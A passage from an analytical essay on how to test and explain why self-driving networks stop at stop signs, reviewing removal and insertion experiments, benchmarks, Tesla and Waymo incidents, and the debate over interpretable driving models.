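| Model | Input | Effect of the textures |
|---|---|---|
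| HiP-AD | Six cameras | None |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar (laser scanner) | None |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | None |
| SimLingo | One front camera | Stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios |

This doesn't show that all three models can recognize a dirty stop sign. PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive images, so no texture could have affected it. For TransFuser++, a texture changes the camera image but not the shape that the lidar measures.

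The result for HiP-AD, the remaining network, is also ambiguous. It may have recognised the sign under the snow, or it may have ignored the sign and stopped for the painted word, the junction layout or the traffic, which were all the same on both routes. A good driver would stop whether or not the sign was obscured, so a policy that uses the sign and one that ignores it should both pass this test.

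When SimLingo failed, it still stopped, but too far from the line, which CARLA penalises. Only the texture differed between the paired routes, so the look of the sign probably affects where SimLingo stops, perhaps because the network uses it to judge distance. SimLingo was the only one of the four models that got worse, so it is the only one for which the test provides evidence that the visible sign matters.

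However, this evidence is limited. The two percentages match one and six runs out of 18, and six pairs of routes with three random seeds would give 18 runs. If those were the actual counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time.

*Fail2Drive* provides a version of CARLA with one map tile that lacks the painted STOP, so that researchers can test whether a policy is using the paint. It reports no separate results for this tile. At a junction there, a researcher could compare a clean sign with no sign.

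| Clean sign, no paint | No sign, no paint | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Drives on | Without the paint, the stop depends on the sign |
| Stops | Stops | Something else is enough, such as traffic or the shape of the junction |
| Drives on | Drives on | The sign isn't enough here, and the policy may need the paint |

Repeating both runs with the paint restored would complete the comparison and show whether the sign and the paint are redundant cues. They could be redundant in CARLA, because most of the stop signs on the routes that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn used were painted on the road, and a network trained there could have learned to use the paint as a cue.

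Removing parts of a construction site had much larger effects. The site partly blocks the car's lane, so the car has to steer around it. The scores below, out of 100, combine driving quality with the share of routes completed successfully.

| Model | What the researchers removed | Complete site | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | The main warning sign | 33.15 | 0.00 |
| SimLingo | The main warning sign | 75.74 | 56.12 |
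| PlanT 2.0 | The cones, leaving the warning sign | 100.00 | 0.00 |

TransFuser++ apparently needed the warning sign to get around the construction site, although it rarely succeeded even with the sign in place. The developers think it had memorised the lidar pattern of CARLA's standard construction site, because SimLingo has no lidar and its performance fell much less. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

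PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones, and the warning sign alone had no effect. The same team had already found this in open-loop tests, but here the planner was driving. It also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line, where CARLA's construction sites have cones. Removing the cones and adding a cone-like object therefore support the same conclusion about which cue PlanT 2.0 uses. No comparable pair of results exists for the stop sign.

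### Erasing signs from real photographs

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) applied the removal test to images of real streets. They took the busiest front-camera image from each of 210 drives in Boston and Singapore. They erased one object at a time by inpainting and ran NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1 on every version. They then ranked the objects in each scene by how far, on average, removing each one moved the planned path.

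Only eight of the roughly 3,000 objects were stop signs. Two of them ranked as the most influential object in their scene, and one more made the top three. An average scene had about 14 objects, so a random ranking would put at least two of the eight signs first about one time in ten. Chance could therefore explain why stop signs ranked first more often than cars (5.0% of the time) or traffic lights (7.7%). In another scene, the top-ranked object was one the detector had labelled a tennis racket.

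The rankings were also unstable when Panda and colleagues ran the whole experiment with three random seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and 39.7% of the top-three objects stayed in the top three. Random rankings of 14 objects would give an object the same rank in all three runs about 0.5% of the time, so the results were better than pure noise but still far too unstable to support a claim about one sign at one junction.

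Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. Redundant cues could well produce this pattern. In one of their examples, a pedestrian on the crosswalk and two red lights all indicate that the car should stop. Small random differences could then determine which cue ranks highest. Running the unedited image repeatedly would show how large these differences are.

Three features of the set-up make the stop-sign result hard to use:

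- The score measures how far the path moved, so a sideways shift counts as much as a missed stop.
- Alpamayo normally receives several cameras and a series of frames. Here it received one still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blank, so even the unedited scenes were unusual inputs.
- The model also expects a record of the car's recent motion, which could keep it braking after the sign had gone.

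Larger objects tended to matter more. Those that ranked first covered about 39,000 pixels on average, and those that ranked second about 14,000. Stop signs are usually far smaller, so it is a little more striking that two of them ranked first, but eight signs are too few to estimate anything from.

The same study tracked how each removal changed the network's internal activity. In the part that processes language and images together, removing an object hardly changed activity in the first 15 or so layers. Later layers showed larger differences, especially when buses were removed. The typical difference was tiny again in the signal passed to the module that generates the path, but that module then amplified it, often by a factor of 50 or more. A small change in that signal when a stop sign is removed therefore doesn't show that the sign had little effect on the driving.

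Panda and colleagues sorted the removals by whether the activity at the handover changed by more or less than the median, and did the same for the accuracy of the output. Both changes were above the median in 33% of cases and below it in another 33%. In about 17%, the handover barely changed but the output did, and they infer that the object's influence took another route through the network. They may be right, but this way of sorting always produces some mixed cases unless the two measures agree perfectly. If the measures were unrelated, each of the four groups would contain 25% of cases. The figures therefore show a moderate link between the handover and the output, which can be explained without another route.

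They also looked for evidence that the network represents objects by name, and found essentially none. Their tool comes from research on language models, and they doubt it works on this kind of network. Gagvani and colleagues used a different method on a different planner and did find internal features that respond to stop signs.

### Adding hazards to real scenes

Several studies from 2026 do the opposite and add a reason to brake to a scene that had none. Two of them used obstacles instead of signs, but they test whether a network that recognises a reason to stop will act on it, which any explanation based on the sign has to assume.

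In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the self-driving car's path in more than 4,000 real scenes. They kept the object consistent across all the camera views and past frames that the six tested driving models use, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. They then compared each model's plans with and without the object.

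The six models reacted weakly. In the best case, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead of Alpamayo 1.5, the share of safe plans rose by about 36 percentage points, but 62% of plans were still unsafe. AutoVLA barely reacted to the crossing pedestrian, and in 34.9% of scenes its planned path moved by less than five centimetres on average.

The inserted objects might have looked fake, but Theodoridis and colleagues report that a standard object detector found 99.3% of them in the front-camera images. They also checked 100 views by hand for objects wrongly drawn in front of or behind something else, and found none. By the calculation used above for ChauffeurNet, the rate of such errors is below 3%.

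The most convincing check used scenes with a real stationary vehicle ahead, inserted no objects, and changed only the car's speed reading so that a collision was imminent. The three models tested this way made safe plans only 6% to 7% of the time.

When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the written reasoning of the two Alpamayo models usually mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, yet most of the plans didn't brake enough. Failure to recognise the hazard therefore doesn't explain all of the results. The researchers also paired the reasoning from one version of a scene with the images from the other. Showing the models the hazard seemed to improve safety more than giving them text that called for a stop.

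Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied the same problem inside Alpamayo 1.5. They made pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the network's visual activity (0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it.

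They then measured which inputs the plans depended on. In 120 real clips, removing the record of the car's past motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Steering depended much more on the cameras. In another simulated test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, eight metres ahead. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

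The network could brake when forced to. Cercola and colleagues left its weights unchanged and added a term to the path generator that pushed the path away from the obstacle. In 24 closed-loop scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, the car hit the vehicle in 13 scenes without the term and in none with it.

A network like this could detect a stop sign and even give it as the reason for stopping, yet brake mostly because the car is already slowing down. But these cases involved obstacles that required hard or unusual braking, which human drivers seldom do. Stopping at signs is routine, so a network could be better at it.

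### Adding stop signs

Luo and colleagues tested stop signs directly in their reconstructed junctions. Their main score is the share of approaches on which the plan brings the car to a proper stop before the line.

| | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Proper stops before extra training | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Proper stops after four rounds | 89.7% | 66.7% |
| Unnecessary braking, sign on the cross street, after four rounds | 3.6% | 0.0% |

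Before the extra training, both models very rarely stopped properly at a visible stop sign. Afterwards, both usually stopped, and they hardly ever braked when the sign was on the other road, so they had evidently learned something more specific than stopping at every junction. These figures come from only ten independent approaches, and ReCogDrive's score varied widely between rounds (42.2%, 65.9%, 45.7% and 66.7%). The cue could be the sign, the stop line or some feature of the junctions themselves.

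Luo and colleagues retrained only ReCogDrive's path-planning module and left the part that processes the camera image unchanged. Before the retraining, when the car never stopped properly, that part must already have been supplying whatever cue the planner now uses.

Theodoridis and colleagues saw something similar with their inserted hazards. After they retrained only ReCogDrive's path module, for just 276 steps, the benefit of seeing the hazard rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points. The training included objects placed harmlessly beside the car's path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for anything that looked pasted in. The retrained model also began to brake for animals, which were not in the training data.

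Luo and colleagues also measured how often each model, once stopped, planned to wait until the cross traffic had passed. AutoVLA improved from 46.1% to 98.4%, but ReCogDrive stayed at about 59%. If ReCogDrive had learned to stop because of the crossing cars, it should also have become better at waiting for them. Its new stops more likely depend on something stationary, such as the sign, the line or the layout of the junction.

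## If the sign did cause the stop, is the stopping behaviour justified?

Even if the right tests show that the stop sign caused the stop, the car may have been wrong to stop. The tests explain the braking by identifying what in the input produced it, but justifying it requires a reason why a car ought to brake there. That reason comes from traffic law, the layout of the road and the people on it.

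In April 2021 a Tesla owner, Andy Weedman, found that his Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives he noticed a roadside billboard that, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, reminded drivers to stop for school buses and showed a stop sign. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes a follow-up video in which the car brakes from 35 miles per hour to a standstill in the road while on Autopilot. A heatmap highlighting the printed sign would probably have identified the cause correctly, but the stop would have been just as dangerous for anyone driving behind.

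Weedman inferred the cause from repeated stops in one place. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) came closer to an intervention. They inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a split second, and a Tesla on Autopilot suddenly stopped in the road.

In Arizona, Jason Carr ran an informal removal test on Waymo's driverless cars. He stood near the edge of a road wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. According to CarExpert, a car stopped, then drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Hiding the shirt is the better test, because walking away removes the person as well as the sign. CarScoops reports that some viewers thought the car may have stopped because Carr seemed about to step into traffic, so he tried again from the footpath. A plain T-shirt in the same spot would have been a useful control. This stop is less clearly wrong than the one at the billboard, because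 cars should stop for a crossing guard, who also stands at the roadside with a stop sign.

A stop can also be lawful when the sign did not cause it. For example, the self-play policy that stops only for traffic can obey the law at a stop sign when another car is coming.

The right action at a stop sign can change when a police officer is directing traffic. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If an officer waves a car through a junction and it halts for the stop sign anyway, the sign caused the stop, but the stop is wrong. If the officer signals a stopped car to keep waiting, a policy that follows only the stop-sign rule will drive on when it shouldn't.

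### Who needs to know what

People who ask why a car stopped often need different things.

| Person | What they need to know | What would tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Whether this stop is right, and whether to step in | The road itself, and how often the car stops by mistake |
| Engineer | Which cue triggered the stop, and what would change it | Interventions on the scene |
| Crash investigator | What caused this event, and what the car should have done | Logs, and tests on the software version that was in the car |
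| Regulator | How often the fleet stops when it should, and only then | Failure rates over many junctions |

"The car detected a stop sign" would have been a true explanation but a poor guide for Weedman, who needed to press the accelerator. The engineer needs that explanation because it shows what to fix. A regulator can often look only at error rates, at least until a repair fails and somebody has to find out why.

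### From one stop to the next

Most people who ask why the car stopped also want to know whether it will stop next time. The argument from one stop to future stops needs several premises:

1. The sign caused this stop.
2. The policy follows a stable rule, so it responds to other stop signs as it did to this one.
3. The tests cover the conditions that the car will meet.
4. The failure rate in those conditions is known and low enough.

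A heatmap is relevant only to whether the sign caused this stop, and even then it is mainly useful for choosing what to test. Removing the sign from the scene can answer that question, but it can't establish whether the other three premises are true.

To show that the rule is stable, the engineer has to repeat the intervention at many junctions and rerun at least some of the tests after each software update.

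Test coverage matters because a failure rate depends on the mix of conditions in which it was measured. Suppose a car misses 0.1% of stop signs with paint on the road and 20% of those without it. If 1% of the signs on the test routes lack paint, the measured failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3%. In a town where 30% lack paint, the same car with the same network would miss about 6%.

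We can learn almost nothing about the failure rate from one stop. The calculation that gave a limit of about 14% for ChauffeurNet's 20 scenarios gives a limit of 95% for a single success. Showing at the same level of confidence that a car misses no more than one sign in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent approaches without a failure. Even that rate may be too high, because a car that meets ten stop signs a day would run three or four a year.

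Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how the argument can fail in practice. American school buses signal other drivers to stop with flashing red lights and a small stop sign on a folding arm. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (December 2025) reported that Waymo had found a software fault that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo had validated a fix and installed it on every affected vehicle by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

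A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the recorded violations had happened after the fix, so the problem had not gone away. The fix may still have helped. All 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, while the cars have had about a year since then to commit more violations, and comparing the rates would also require a count of the stopped buses that the cars met.

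In one of the cases from Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The stop arm could have caused the stop, and a heatmap from that moment could have been bright on the arm, but this would not have protected the student, because the car also had to stay stopped.

### Reasons in words

Some newer driving models output a reason in words along with a planned path. A passenger may take that reason as a justification and an engineer as an explanation, but it can be sensible without being what caused the model to output that path.

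Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations from rationalisations in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). An introspective explanation is based on the system's internal state and represents how the input caused the behaviour, while a rationalisation justifies the behaviour afterwards. They argue that a rationalisation can help users accept the car but is less helpful for understanding what causes its behaviour.

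"Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles" describes an attempt to produce introspective explanations by connecting a text generator to the network that controls the car. In one version, the generator used the controller's own attention map. In another, it had its own map, and training penalised differences between the two maps. For comparison, a version with no such connection produced rationalisations.

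The connection guarantees less than the name suggests, because two networks can attend to the same patch of image and use different information from it. The generator also receives the controller's predicted acceleration, so it can write a plausible sentence linking the slowdown to a stop sign even if the controller responded to something else. The paper's diagram of the system shows two sentences for a slowdown, one about a stop sign and the other about turning right.

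The training data add to the doubt. Kim and colleagues asked online workers to watch recorded drives and explain them as a driving instructor would. They acknowledge that the results are often an observer's rationalisations. They count the connection as an improvement because it makes the generated text match those rationalisations better. A closer match makes the text a better justification, but not necessarily a better explanation of the network.

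In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can tell what matters in a street scene. They call an object active if removing it would have changed the recorded car's motion, dormant if it could soon start to matter, and a distractor otherwise. For example, a pedestrian waiting by a crosswalk is dormant, and a parked car on the shoulder is a distractor. They put 7,285 questions about these objects to ten driving models and three general-purpose models that accept images. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four models did worse than guessing, perhaps partly because answers the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong.

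They also compared each model's planned paths with the path the human driver took.

| Model | Type | Correct answers | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | General | 70.6% | 1.79 m |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | General | 62.9% | 7.71 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | Driving | 54.9% | 0.68 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Driving | 36.9% | 1.31 m |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1, and Chembu and colleagues conclude that the two are uncorrelated. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.5, so a fairly strong link is still possible. The models in the table do show that a good path doesn't guarantee good answers, or the reverse.

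The questions are also about what influenced the recorded car, which a human was driving. A correct answer shows that the model can identify what would matter to a driver, but the model's own path may depend on something else. Even for the human driver, a cause as the benchmark defines it differs from a justification. If a crossing car would have made the driver stop anyway, removing the stop sign changes nothing, so the sign isn't active, even though it still makes the stop compulsory.

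Eight of the ten driving models did better on active objects than on distractors, which suggests that they tend to classify distractors as influential. Such a model might well classify a stop sign as influential even when it faces the other road.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to stated reasons. On one scene, the researchers replaced the models' written reasoning with reasons that called for conflicting actions. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same in every condition they tried. The path from OpenREAD, another driving model, stayed the same whenever the images were available. So in that scene, the written reasons didn't determine the path when the models had the images. One scene can't show how common this is, but the result fits Manalu and colleagues' earlier finding that Alpamayo-1.5's path often departs from its stated reason.

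It might help to train a model to consider what would have happened if the cause had been absent. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* tested this on five small open models, which watched accident videos and chose to stop, slow down or keep going. The researchers then masked parts of the videos from before the collision. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before any reinforcement learning:

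| What the mask covered | Decisions changed, ordinary training | Decisions changed, trained to reason about alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| The object that caused the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| An irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

People who took the same test changed their decisions mostly when the mask covered the cause. The model's decisions did not follow this pattern, with or without the extra reasoning. A mask over plain background changed about half of the model's decisions, so some of the changes may be due to the mask itself or to chance, and these could hide a weak effect of covering the real cause.

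The extra reasoning made the model more cautious. On ordinary videos without accidents, versions trained with it chose to stop or slow down 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 12% to 25% for versions trained without it. A model like this would do well in a test containing only stop signs, and its explanation might cite the sign each time. The models were small and were not controlling a vehicle, so the figures may not apply to a system like Alpamayo.

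### Should a detector trigger the stop?

Some researchers would avoid the problem by building models whose reasoning people can follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. She adds that a saliency map shows which part of an image influences a network but not what the network does with that part. She also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, although her case is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, which are very unlike video from a car.

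At a junction, Rudin's approach could mean a stop-sign detector and a written rule that brakes when the detector fires. Tesla describes its Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control in roughly these terms, as a feature that slows and stops the car when it detects lights and signs. With such a rule, an investigator could read the cause of a stop from a log, and an engineer would know without an experiment that the rule brakes only when the detector fires.

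However, that wouldn't justify the stop. If Weedman's car used a detector in this way, the log would have recorded "stop sign", but the car would still have stopped in the middle of the road. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) records a similar stop for a restaurant's logo. The detector is usually a learned network itself, so explaining why it fired at a logo again requires heatmaps and interventions. A detection also doesn't establish that a sign applies to the car's lane, that no officer is overriding it, or that the car will notice a sign behind a parked van. Fixing false detections can also create new errors. Jalopnik points out that a detector trained to ignore signs on billboards might ignore a real sign in front of one.

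The case for learned policies begins with the many driving situations that no rule covers. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes driving as a social behaviour in which people wave one another ahead at stop signs and improvise when the traffic lights fail. A learned policy can pick up cues that nobody thought to write down. On this view, engineers should judge a car by how it behaves in tests. Examiners already judge learner drivers this way, by watching them drive rather than inspecting their brains.

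That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people learn about signs in much the same way. An examiner who sees a learner stop at a few signs can therefore assume that the learner knows what a stop sign is. A network that stops at the same signs may be responding to the paint on the road instead. Behavioural tests of a network therefore need many more junctions, including unusual ones where the cues don't appear together. Even then, the tests can miss something, as they did when Waymo's school-bus fix passed validation.

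The case for an explicit rule seems stronger for stop signs than for driving in general, because the law is short and the sign has a standard shape. An engineer could also keep the learned policy and add a detector that can trigger stops but not prevent them. If the policy missed 5% of signs and the detector missed 2%, and their misses were independent, the car would miss only 0.1%. But the misses would not be independent, because snow on a sign or a van in front of it can make both miss it. The engineer would therefore have to measure the failure rate of the combination on the road, just as for either part alone. The car would also make the needless stops of both, including any at billboards.
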